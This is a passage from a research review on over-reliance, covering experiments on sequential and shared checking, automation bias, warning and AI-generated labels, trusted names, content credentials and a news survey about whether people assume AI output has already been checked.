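The evidence for the difference is not very strong, because it comes from only five defects and 42 people. The researchers report a p-value of 0.029, but their test statistic would give about 0.07 in a two-sided test, so they seem to have tested only for a difference in the direction they predicted. Registering the study in advance makes that choice more defensible, but a result so close to the usual cut-off needs repeating. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people filled gift bags with cotton balls, and they performed no differently alone than with a robot or a human partner. There was only a tendency for those who worked with the robot to report making less effort.

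The second check was still well worth having. Students reduced the robot's five misses to 1.7, so the robot and a student together left fewer than 2 of the 96 defects, assuming the student didn't remove any correct marks. A student alone left about 19. The loss of attention still mattered, because a fully attentive second checker would have left less than one.

### What the marks may have done

The students working alone saw no marks, so the experiment changed both what people believed about an earlier inspection and what they saw on the screen. A red square around one capacitor can draw a student's eye away from a scratch elsewhere, even if the student has no opinion about the robot.

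The two groups had also had different practice. By the last 80 images, the students working alone had found nearly 60 defects themselves, while the others had gone through 240 images with no unmarked defects. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, cites research on mammography and baggage screening showing that people often miss things they rarely find. This may explain some of the second group's extra misses, and it would also affect someone who had spent an hour alone inspecting flawless boards.

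The students also had some reason to trust the robot. As far as they could tell, it had found all of the first 72 defects, so paying a little less attention after that wasn't clearly a mistake.

Two design changes would help separate these explanations. Researchers could show everyone the same marks and vary only what they say about where the marks came from. Or they could tell people about an earlier inspection without showing them any marks, which is what Cymek did next.

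### Believing in an earlier check without seeing it

In Cymek's first experiment, 60 people searched 320 images that resembled mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. Some worked alone. Others believed that they were the first or second inspector in a team of two, and that only the team's joint result would count. To make this convincing, people in the second position had to wait about eight minutes, supposedly for their partner to finish the first batch of images. They didn't see the partner's results.

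Each block of 80 images contained nine targets. People working alone found 3.6 of them on average, first inspectors 4.5 and second inspectors 4.1. These differences could easily be due to chance, and they are the opposite of what social loafing would predict. The groups also did not differ clearly in how long they searched or how much of the images they uncovered.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing the assumption of prior review, and it showed no harm. Second inspectors believed someone had already searched the same images, yet they searched as well as people working alone. But they had no reason to think their partner was good at the task, and with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. They also had nothing else to do, unlike a manager with many other documents to read that morning.

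In Cymek's experiment, the first and second inspectors in each pair together found 71 percent of the targets on average, close to the 73 percent expected from their individual detection rates if their misses were independent. The task favoured independent misses, though, because finding an E hidden in random noise depends partly on who happens to look carefully at the right spot, whereas a plausible wrong number can get past everyone.

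In a second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors did see marks. Cymek had scripted the marks to show every target in the first three blocks and none in the last, as if a good partner had become tired. In that last block, second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone. Their detection didn't clearly suffer after a long run of accurate marks, once there were no marks to draw their eyes away. This fits the idea that the marks themselves caused some of the drop in detection in the robot experiment. The result isn't conclusive, because people may have noticed that the marks had stopped. Second inspectors uncovered about as much of each image in the last block as before, or slightly more, while the other groups uncovered less over time.

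The position in the sequence did make a difference. First inspectors, who knew that a partner would see their marks, spent 8.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.0 for second inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds and didn't differ clearly from either group. Second inspectors also made far fewer false alarms, averaging 0.4 over the session, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors. Cymek suggests that second inspectors needed to be more certain before adding a mark of their own. Similarly, a manager might raise fewer queries about a memo because someone has already been through it. That saves time when the memo is right, but a manager who speaks up only when certain is unlikely to question a number that looks a bit high.

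### What people know about the earlier checker

Two earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022), which Cymek also describes, did find social loafing. Participants did three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemical products. When second checkers couldn't see the first checker's ratings, people in both positions worked as hard as people working alone. But second checkers checked much less and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone when they could see the ratings and the first checker was nearly always right. They didn't put the effort they saved into another task that was theirs alone, so they weren't just dividing their time sensibly. The pairs still found more defects together than one person did.

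Cymek suspects that second checkers cut back so much on checking in the chemical experiment, but not in the image search, because their workload was heavier. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways. If it's right, it's worrying for offices, where people rarely give checking their full attention.

Conte and Jacobs (1997) had participants check a document for errors, a task closer to reading a memo. According to Cymek's summary, people who came after a highly reliable reviewer spent less time on the document and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the earlier reviewer was less reliable.

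Bertović (2016) tested whether a description of the earlier inspector is enough to change how people check. Participants looked for flaws in ultrasound images of a copper component that another inspector had already checked. Bertović told some of them that this inspector was highly experienced and told others only that it was another person. Both groups found about the same number of flaws. However, the first inspector had found only 66 percent of the flaws, and participants discovered this as they worked. Seeing the inspector's performance seems to have influenced them more than Bertović's description.

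Bertović also compared people working alone with first inspectors who expected someone to check after them, and found no difference in how many flaws the two groups detected. The analyst in the memo example grew careless because a second check would follow, but that didn't happen in Bertović's experiment or in either of Cymek's. In all three experiments, though, careful inspection was the participants' only task, and they knew researchers were recording their work.

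These experiments suggest that people check less when they have seen that the earlier checker is good, and that merely knowing about an earlier check has little effect. This is reassuring only if people can usually tell how good an earlier checker was. In the laboratory, a second inspector who looks carefully soon finds the flaws that a poor partner missed. None of the experiments reproduced the situation in an office, where a careless analyst can seem to have as good a record as a careful one unless the manager checks some of the numbers.

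There is also little research. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues searched six databases for quantitative studies of two-person checking outside healthcare and found nine, most of only fair quality. Four involved proofreading, three chemical manufacturing and two aviation. Within healthcare, Cymek cites a Dutch study of breast cancer screening in which radiologists detected slightly more cancers, but also raised slightly more false alarms, when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's result. Studies comparing two readers with one have had mixed results. They didn't measure effort, so when a second radiologist added little, they can't show whether that radiologist looked less carefully or the cancers were hard to see.

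### Two people watching at the same time

The evidence for a loss is somewhat stronger when two people share responsibility at the same time than when one checks after the other, as in the experiments above. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who monitored an automated process together made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people who monitored it alone. Even when Cymek counted every failure that either partner had found, the pairs did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, the loss disappeared and the pairs did better than individuals.

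*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs with individuals on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without properly checking other information. This bias can lead people to miss an event because the aid didn't alert them to it, or to follow a wrong instruction that their other instruments contradict. Pairs were as likely as individuals to make each kind of error.

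Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 144 students flew a simple simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated monitor told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Across all conditions, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

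The researchers found no significant difference between pairs and individuals, which is a surprisingly poor result for the pairs. If each person misses about 31 percent of the unannounced events and the misses are independent, only about 0.6 of the six events should get past both people. The co-pilot may have left the gauges to the pilot, or may have been distracted by the 75 multiplication problems that the researchers assigned as a stand-in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The result could also be due to both people depending on the same monitor, which left them without an alert for the same events. This shared dependence probably occurs in offices too, where an analyst and a manager may both read a summary from the same chatbot and neither opens the original document.

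Skitka's team also tried three kinds of training. Students who heard an explanation of the two kinds of error and how people come to make them followed, on average, 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 for those told that they must verify the monitor's instructions and 3.8 for those told that they could. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events students missed, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference.

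Another experiment in the report to NASA shows that people can rely on a checker without having a high opinion of it. Students with the automated monitor missed an average of 2.4 of six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2 of the same six. The students with the monitor thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for watching the gauges tended to make more errors. These students checked too little even though underestimating the monitor should, in theory, have made them check too much, which suggests that correcting people's beliefs about a checker won't always be enough. The monitor did help overall, as students with it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

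### Fact-checking in a crowd

*Perceived Social Presence Reduces Fact-Checking* (Jun, Meng and Johar, 2017) tested whether people check less when they merely sense that others are present. It included eight experiments, with 175 to 385 participants in each, according to HealthDay's *You're Less Apt to Fact-Check Fake News When It's on Social Media* (2017). In one experiment, people read 36 statements presented as headlines from an American news organisation. They could mark each one "true" or "false", or flag it for later fact-checking. Half the participants saw only their own username at the side of the screen. The other half also saw the names of 102 people who were supposedly logged on.

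Participants who thought others were present flagged fewer headlines. Columbia Business School puts the average difference across the experiments at 35 percent. *Fake News Finds Fertile Ground Online* (Reeves, 2017) reports that showing the headlines in a Facebook feed had a similar effect. People who read the feed alone flagged as few headlines as people who read it in a group, perhaps because a social media page already suggests that others are present.

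The researchers considered three explanations. People might leave the checking to others, follow a social norm of taking other people at their word, or feel safer in a crowd and become less vigilant. Only the first is close to the assumption that somebody else has checked.

Their evidence counts against it, at least as the main explanation. People still flagged fewer headlines in company when the researchers told them they would work and earn rewards independently, which removed the reason to rely on others. The same happened when the other users were logged on but not reviewing the same headlines, which left little reason to think those users were checking them.

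The researchers favoured the third explanation, partly because of an experiment in which some people first did an exercise meant to make them more vigilant. In a group setting, those who had done it flagged nearly twice as many headlines as those who hadn't. Reeves describes the exercise as a reminder of people's duties, responsibilities and obligations outside the task. This is weaker support than it looks, because a reminder of one's duties could counteract free riding just as well as a false sense of safety.

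Johar told HealthDay that people might respond to others almost by instinct, and might also feel that others would be responsible for checking. Reeves notes that the data don't directly show that people assumed someone else was looking out for false claims. The study is therefore good evidence that the presence of others can reduce checking, but only weak evidence that this happens because of what people believe about others' checks.

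It's also unclear how much harm the effect would do. Flagging a headline takes one click, and the researchers measured how much people scrutinised headlines, not how well they told true from false. Someone who flags 35 percent fewer headlines may miss few additional false ones if most of the flags they would have added were on true headlines. With AI output, the harm would depend on whether people skip the checks that would have caught important errors.

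### When other people can see the check

In the headline experiments, participants flagged 18 percent of headlines when they believed the group would see their flags, compared with 11 percent when they did not. HealthDay reports that people whose answers would be shared checked as much as those who thought they were alone. Together with the feedback result from *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, this gives some support to the idea that making checks visible can restore them. This approach had also worked in Biswas's simulation, under generous assumptions.

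But people whose work is visible to others may also flag more to look careful, without getting better at choosing what to flag. This may have happened in Cymek's image-search experiment. First inspectors whose marks went to a partner searched longest and made the most false alarms, although neither difference from people working alone was statistically clear.

In an experiment with professional pilots, however, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that instructions making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they had felt accountable, whichever instructions they had received, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to say they felt accountable, so this result doesn't show that firms should make people feel accountable.

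The pilots also tended to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This matters for research that relies on asking people what they checked, because a person can sign a form confirming that they compared a figure with its source and wrongly believe that they did.

### Groups that use AI

Some recent experiments do involve generative AI and more than one person. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 pairs of people hold video discussions with a voice AI agent. In one version, the agent was a third participant in the call and could speak at any time. In another, it stayed at the edge of the call until somebody invited it in. In the third, each person could consult it only in a private breakout room.

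Pairs evaluated the agent more critically when it was in their call, but social norms also pressured them to respond to it, which gave it more chances to influence the discussion. When people consulted it privately, they each decided which of its points to share with their partner. People also used it to support what they already wanted to argue, and they tended not to notice its persuasion because it came as agreement.

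The private version resembles the memo example, because the partner hears a claim without the conversation that produced it. Johnson and colleagues didn't test whether partners believed anyone had checked these claims, but their results suggest that two people who see an AI answer together are more likely to question it than one person who receives it from the other.

Most experiments on over-reliance study one person with one AI system and vary what comes with the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied explanations, sources and internal inconsistencies. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people over-relied less when they saw sources or when a wrong explanation was inconsistent. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people could check a chatbot's answers through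 links or their own web search. One of three kinds of uncertainty cues made them report relying on the chatbot more than they did without cues. One participant who saw these cues didn't verify the answer because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes a little closer to a prior review. Participants judged whether AI answers were correct, some with the help of an explanation from a language model. Those with an explanation accepted more answers than those with only the source document, and they missed errors because they relied on the explanation when they shouldn't have. The explanation was somewhat like a reviewer's approval, since it also recommended a decision. But it came from a model, and people may respond quite differently to a colleague who is accountable for mistakes.

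A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers told people that a colleague or an expert had already reviewed a chatbot's text. The claim that people accept AI errors because they believe someone has already checked the text therefore seems to have been tested only in analogous tasks, with mixed results. Second readers missed more errors in a document after a reliable reviewer had checked it, while second inspectors who knew nothing about their partner's results did as well as people working alone.

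A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give office workers the same chatbot-written memo containing wrong figures and vary only a line at the top, which would say that a named colleague had compared the figures with their sources, that the colleague had read the memo, or that nobody had checked it. A fourth group would see no such line. The researchers would record who opened the sources and who caught the errors, then ask everyone what checks they thought a colleague had done. The fourth group would be the most informative, because most real memos have no such line. If that group checked as little as the group told that a colleague had compared the figures, and said afterwards that they had assumed someone had done so, this would be direct evidence that people assume prior review.

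## Experiments on labels, warnings and trusted names

When an AI output has no record of who checked it, people have to go by other signs, such as a warning, an "AI-generated" label, an expert's name or a company's logo. Many experiments have measured how these signs change what people believe, but very few asked participants whether they thought anyone had checked the output.

### What people conclude from a missing warning

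After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began putting the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on some false news stories. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested how these tags affect belief in stories without one. Fact-checkers can't get to everything, so a missing tag may mean that nobody has checked the story, or that somebody has and found it true. The implied truth effect occurs when readers assume an untagged story has been checked, and so find it more believable than they would on a site with no tags.

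In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them true. One group saw no tags, while the other saw the tag on six of the 12 false headlines. According to *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a later study of images by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, the tag lowered the ratings of headlines that carried it by 3.2 points out of 100 and raised the ratings of headlines without it by 1.1 points.

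In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, a more noticeable tag reading "FALSE" had the same two effects on which headlines people would consider sharing. Among participants who also saw a "TRUE" tag on some of the true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. When verified headlines are tagged too, readers can tell that nobody has checked the untagged ones.

Pennycook and colleagues also asked people what they thought a missing tag meant. A substantial share of those who saw only warnings thought that somebody had verified the untagged headlines. Far fewer thought so among those who also saw "TRUE" tags. This is more direct evidence of an assumed check than the experiments with robots, partners and crowds, because they measured the belief itself and showed that it changes with the tags. But they studied news headlines and professional fact-checkers, and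 people may think differently about AI output and colleagues.

### When the inference is reasonable

Pennycook and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to show that even a perfectly rational reader should believe an untagged headline a little more than before. In a simple version, a reader thinks a headline is equally likely to be true or false, and fact-checkers check a share c of all headlines without error. A true headline is never tagged with a warning, and a false one goes untagged with probability 1 − c. The chance that an untagged headline is true is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − c)), or 1/(2 − c).

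This is 67 percent if fact-checkers cover half of all headlines, and 51 percent if they cover one in twenty. So the inference does harm mainly when readers greatly overestimate how much fact-checkers cover. The misled reader in Lijo's model makes the same kind of mistake.

Participants in the first experiment don't seem to have given the missing tags too much weight. Of the 18 headlines without a tag, 12 (67 percent) were true, compared with 50 percent of all 24. Someone who knew how the researchers had assigned the tags could reasonably have become 17 points more confident that an untagged headline was true, but participants raised their accuracy ratings by only about one point. The comparison is rough because an accuracy rating isn't quite a probability, but the gap is large.

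The formula also explains why "TRUE" tags help. If fact-checkers tag true and false headlines at the same rate, a missing tag is not evidence that a headline is true or false.

Warnings on only a few items could still do more harm than good. In the first experiment, belief fell by 3.2 points for tagged false headlines and rose by 1.1 points for untagged ones. At those rates, average belief in false headlines falls only if fact-checkers tag at least a quarter of them. This estimate is rough because the increase for untagged headlines should shrink when readers rarely see a tag, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of people believing true headlines more.

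Something similar could happen with notes such as "AI-generated, please verify". If an analyst sometimes adds this note, a manager may assume that a memo without it has been verified. Explaining the practice may not fully solve the problem. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which the implied truth effect persisted even when participants were told how the labels work. Adding a note to checked work, like the "TRUE" tag, would probably help more than an explanation.

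### AI labels on headlines and images

An "AI-generated" label shows an item's origin, not whether it is true. People may still take a missing label as a sign that an item is genuine. Three relevant experiments had different results.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half of the true ones and half of the false ones. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 2.7 percentage points, whether or not it was true. Labelling it as false lowered them by 9.3 points. In one condition, only half of the AI-written headlines were labelled, so the researchers could test whether the labels also affected ratings of the unlabelled headlines. They found no such effect, according to Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's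 another doom I haven't thought about*.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a spillover in an April 2025 experiment with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants saw 24 social media posts, each with a claim and an image, and judged whether each claim was true. Both true and false claims appeared with human-made and AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI images, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

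The labels helped a little with false claims that came with AI images. People rejected 84.9 percent of these when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. But in the groups with labels, people were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI images. Based on the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model, accuracy fell by roughly 3 percentage points for the false claims and 5 for the true ones. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who didn't.

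Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labelling some images affects belief in unlabelled ones. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the event in each image had happened. Three of the six AI images had a label, which read "AI-generated" for some participants and "Misleading" for others. Both labels lowered belief in the event by about 9 points out of 100. In the groups with labels, belief in the unlabelled images rose by 1.9 points.

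This spillover may not have been harmful. When the researchers analysed the two kinds of image separately, belief in real photographs rose by 2.4 points, and people were right to believe those more. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance, as could the difference between the two increases. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content under EU law, lists greater belief in unlabelled misleading AI content among the possible downsides of labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues' result is only weak evidence of that downside for images.

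### Why the label studies disagree

Altay and Gilardi's experiment may have been too small to detect a spillover. They divided participants among five conditions, so about 400 people were in the condition with missing labels, and only half of them rated accuracy. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, the spillover was about a third as large as the effect of the warning. A third of 2.7 points is 0.9 points, and the margin of error for a similar comparison in Altay and Gilardi's study was about 2.5 points. Their result is therefore compatible with a spillover like the one in the headline experiments of 2017.

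The studies also looked for spillovers in different kinds of content. Altay and Gilardi tested whether people believed AI-written headlines more when the label was missing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found their effect for false claims with human-made images, most of which had correctly received no label. For example, an old photograph with a false caption correctly has no label because a camera took it, but people seem to have treated the missing label as support for the caption too.

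The origin of an image also matters more than the origin of a headline. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and it loses that value if a model made it, while a headline about a strike is just as true if ChatGPT wrote it. A reader therefore has better reason to draw conclusions from a missing AI label on an image than on a headline.

The instructions may also have mattered. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told the groups with labels that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated, while Altay and Gilardi did not explain the labels in their experiment on spillover. Someone who knows about a detection system has more reason to think that an unlabelled item has passed it.

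Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two explanations for the spillover they found. People may assume that the platform labels everything false, or the labels may draw their attention to AI and away from older tricks such as misleading captions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but many participants seem to have used the labels as a guide without believing that they were complete. In the group where every AI image had a correct label, 67.3 percent said they had noticed AI images without one. The question was leading, so the true share may be lower.

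### What a label does to the labelled text

Labeling text as AI-generated usually lowers belief in it slightly. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The line lowered perceived accuracy by 4.1 percent of the scale. It didn't make people more worried about misinformation in general, so there is little reason to expect labels on some items to make readers more careful with everything else.

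Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* (2026) reports an experiment in China in which 433 participants read eight AI-written posts about health, four accurate and four misleading, some with a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice made accurate posts seem less credible and misleading ones more credible. Some readers may have taken "detected" to mean that a system had examined the post. The notice may also have made readers less sure of their judgments about both kinds of post. In a pretest, Lin and Zhang had selected accurate posts that scored above 3.5 out of 5 for credibility and misleading posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so anything that pushed ratings towards the middle would produce the same pattern.

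A label's effect also depends on what people believe about the other items they see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which researchers showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and said that either an AI or a person had written them. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. An AI label may therefore have little effect in an office where everyone drafts with AI.

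### Expert authors and human oversight

An expert's name seems a more obvious reason to skip a check than a missing label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a message supporting each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. The researchers told some that a policy expert had written it, told others that an expert AI model had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

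About 92 percent of people believed what they were told about who wrote the message: 89.3 percent of those told it was a human expert and 94.6 percent of those told it was an AI. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The named author did not significantly affect this increase, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

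The result is good evidence against a large effect of an expert's name on persuasion in this setting. A small effect is still possible, since the researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 3 points. Among people who believed what they were told about the author, the human expert's message raised support by 1.8 points more than the AI's, a difference close to statistical significance.

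The experiment provides less evidence about missed errors, because the researchers had corrected the factual mistakes in the messages, leaving no known error for a trusting reader to miss. A reader may also believe that an expert wrote a message without assuming that anyone else checked it afterwards.

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment varied how much human involvement the label "AI-generated" implied. They told some participants that it meant AI had only improved a text's clarity and style, others that AI had written a first draft, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered belief only among participants who were told that AI had done everything and those who got no explanation. So readers who see a labelled headline without an explanation seem to assume that no human was involved, which is the opposite of assuming that someone has already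 checked the text.

The explanations that removed this doubt hinted at human work but didn't mention a check. That hint was apparently enough for readers to treat the headline like any other, though a person who turns an AI draft into an article may correct the grammar and leave every number as it was.

Evidence on explicit statements of human oversight is thinner and less clear. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites research in which news readers preferred disclosures that mention human oversight. It also describes a study in which detailed disclosures about AI use, human oversight, accountability and transparency led readers to check sources more, but lowered their reported trust and their subscriptions. Because these disclosures combined several statements, the effect of the statement about human oversight can't be separated from the rest. It may have reassured readers while the details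 about AI worried them.

LeeYouk also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. This gives people a reason not to disclose it. An analyst who admits that a growth figure came from a chatbot may look worse than one who says nothing, so a memo with no disclosure is poor evidence that no AI was involved or that someone checked the result.

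### General and specific warnings

Many companies put a warning under a chatbot's answers saying that it can make mistakes. To judge whether this works, Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that a warning might change: skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision, and verification may come between the two. The client in the memo example might doubt the growth figure but sign the lease anyway because the offer expires that evening. Someone else might reject the figure without checking it.

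All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification, two examined skepticism, and none examined all three. So when a warning fails to change people's decisions, researchers usually can't tell whether people ignored it, had doubts but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

General warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one randomised trial in the review, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, warning people about AI as a source lowered their trust in AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims it had made. In a third, 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. A permanent disclaimer, like the other two remedies in the study, reduced over-reliance in some conditions but mostly didn't help people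 tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the wrong advice.

A warning that appears under every answer can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. At best, it lowers their trust in all answers. It may have even less effect on a manager who assumes that an analyst has already checked the figure.

More specific help seems to work better than general warnings. In one study, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Source citations reduced over-reliance in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, possibly because they make checking easier. In Lijo's model, a general warning can only raise a reader's estimate of the error rate. A link to the right source or a description of typical errors can also help the reader find errors faster, so a check that was too slow to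 be worth doing may become worthwhile.

Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the kind of content, so it remains unclear whether people are naturally more careful with medical advice, for example, than with opening hours. Specific warnings might also have an implied truth effect. If a tool warns users only about its citations, they may trust its numbers more than they should. Researchers could easily test this by planting errors in both the citations and the numbers.

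Researchers have hardly tested the effect of a company's name. A customer who asks an insurer's chatbot about a policy has some reason to think that the company knows its own rules and has checked what the chatbot says about them. A Canadian tribunal has held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer, but being responsible for an answer does not mean having checked it. Gallegos and colleagues' result suggests that a name may matter less than one would expect. However, the experts in their study were anonymous, and readers could judge the messages' arguments for themselves, which few customers can do with a refund rule.

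To measure the effect of a trusted name, researchers could show people the same wrong answer about a policy under a well-known company's logo, an unknown company's logo or no logo. They would need to record whether people opened the policy itself, and ask them who they thought had checked the answer. Without that question, researchers might mistake trust in the company's technology for a belief that its staff had read the answer.

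### Explanations that look like a second check

An AI tool can also produce something that resembles a review. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, explanations from a language model led people to miss errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 Americans judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could check the answers against the full article, and another against the three passages that best matched the answer. The third group had only the language model's explanation, and read in the instructions that "a different AI will check the answer".

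| Help available | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the acceptance and accuracy figures, assuming exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. People with the explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with the passages did. Most of this difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because people with the explanation also accepted nearly all the correct answers. A company that measured only overall accuracy and speed might conclude that the explanations were a success.

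The supposed check was weak. GPT-OSS:20B, the model that had produced the original answers, also wrote the explanations, and the researchers had told it to justify why each answer was appropriate. For some of the wrong answers, it explained why they were incorrect instead, and the researchers left those explanations in. But a reviewer told to defend a document will let more errors through than one told to find them, and participants didn't know which instruction the model had received.

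An explanation is easy to mistake for a check because it refers to the article, gives reasons and ends in a verdict, as a careful colleague's note would. But a colleague who checks a figure starts from the source and may find a different number. A model that starts from the answer can usually find something in the article that seems to support it, especially if the answer is a summary. In the experiment, explanations raised acceptance much more for lists and summaries than for short facts such as a study's location.

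Asking people whether they trust the explanation may not reveal the problem. All three groups trusted the material they were given about equally, rating it 5.5 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale. But people given the explanation had more trust in the AI that produced the answers. They rated it 5.4, compared with 4.1 for those given the full article and 4.3 for those given the passages. They seem to have assumed that the original answers had passed a review.

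The experiment doesn't prove that belief in a second check caused the missed errors. The content of the explanation may have persuaded people, whether or not they thought it was a check. People in that group also couldn't open the article, so they had little else to judge the answer by. A user with a link to the source might do better, although one in a hurry might not click it. Researchers could test the effect of the belief separately by giving two groups the same explanation, telling one that an AI had checked the answer and the other that an AI had been asked to defend it.

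For now, the results favour showing people the relevant passages instead of the whole article. People given the passages were faster and, on these figures, accepted no more wrong answers. But they rejected about 16 percent of the correct answers, compared with 9 percent for people given the full article.

### What content credentials certify

Content credentials are a provenance record stored in a file. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe the version from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted. When someone creates an image, the software can record the tool, the author and the editing history in the file, then add a cryptographic signature. Others can use the signature to check who signed the record and whether anyone has changed it since.

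LeeYouk notes that the credentials support claims about provenance but don't establish that the content is accurate. A real photograph of a flooded warehouse keeps valid credentials when someone posts it with the wrong city and year. An AI-generated chart can have credentials that correctly name the model even if its figures are wrong.

The credentials don't show that anyone checked the content, either. Suppose the memo about refrigerated storage had a complete editing history. It might show that a chatbot supplied the paragraph with the growth figure and that the manager edited it that evening. A client could easily take the manager's name as a sign of approval, although the manager had only fixed a clumsy sentence. The record would need an entry for what the manager compared with a source to be useful here. Even then, the signature would guarantee only that the manager had made that entry.

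Missing credentials are weak evidence too. Taking a screenshot removes them, and some platforms strip them from uploaded files, so many genuine photographs have none. Someone who wants to hide the use of AI can remove them just as easily.

People can confuse a reliable record with reliable content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which participants did this with indicators similar to C2PA's. The 15 viewers in LeeYouk's study saw more detailed disclosures, which included the creator's purpose, the techniques used and sometimes the source images. They didn't always trust what an image showed, even when they thought well of its disclosure. The detail may have helped them judge the two separately, but the study was small, and viewers who know that researchers are asking about trust probably think harder about it than people scrolling through a feed.

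## Surveys and interviews about what people believe has been checked

Most surveys and interviews about AI don't ask people whether they think somebody has already checked what they read. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* did ask this about news. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries for the report in June and July 2025. On average, 33 percent thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 25 percent in the UK and 44 percent in Argentina.

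Many people therefore believe that AI-assisted news is checked before publication, but most don't think this happens regularly. Among people who strongly trust the news, 57 percent thought journalists regularly make these checks, compared with 19 percent of those who strongly distrust it. People may trust the news because they think journalists check AI output, or they may think so because they already trust journalists. In the second case, many readers are guessing about the checks from their general opinion of the press. The survey also can't show whether the 33 percent are wrong about newsrooms, or whether their belief makes them read the news less carefully.

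### A privacy law that didn't apply

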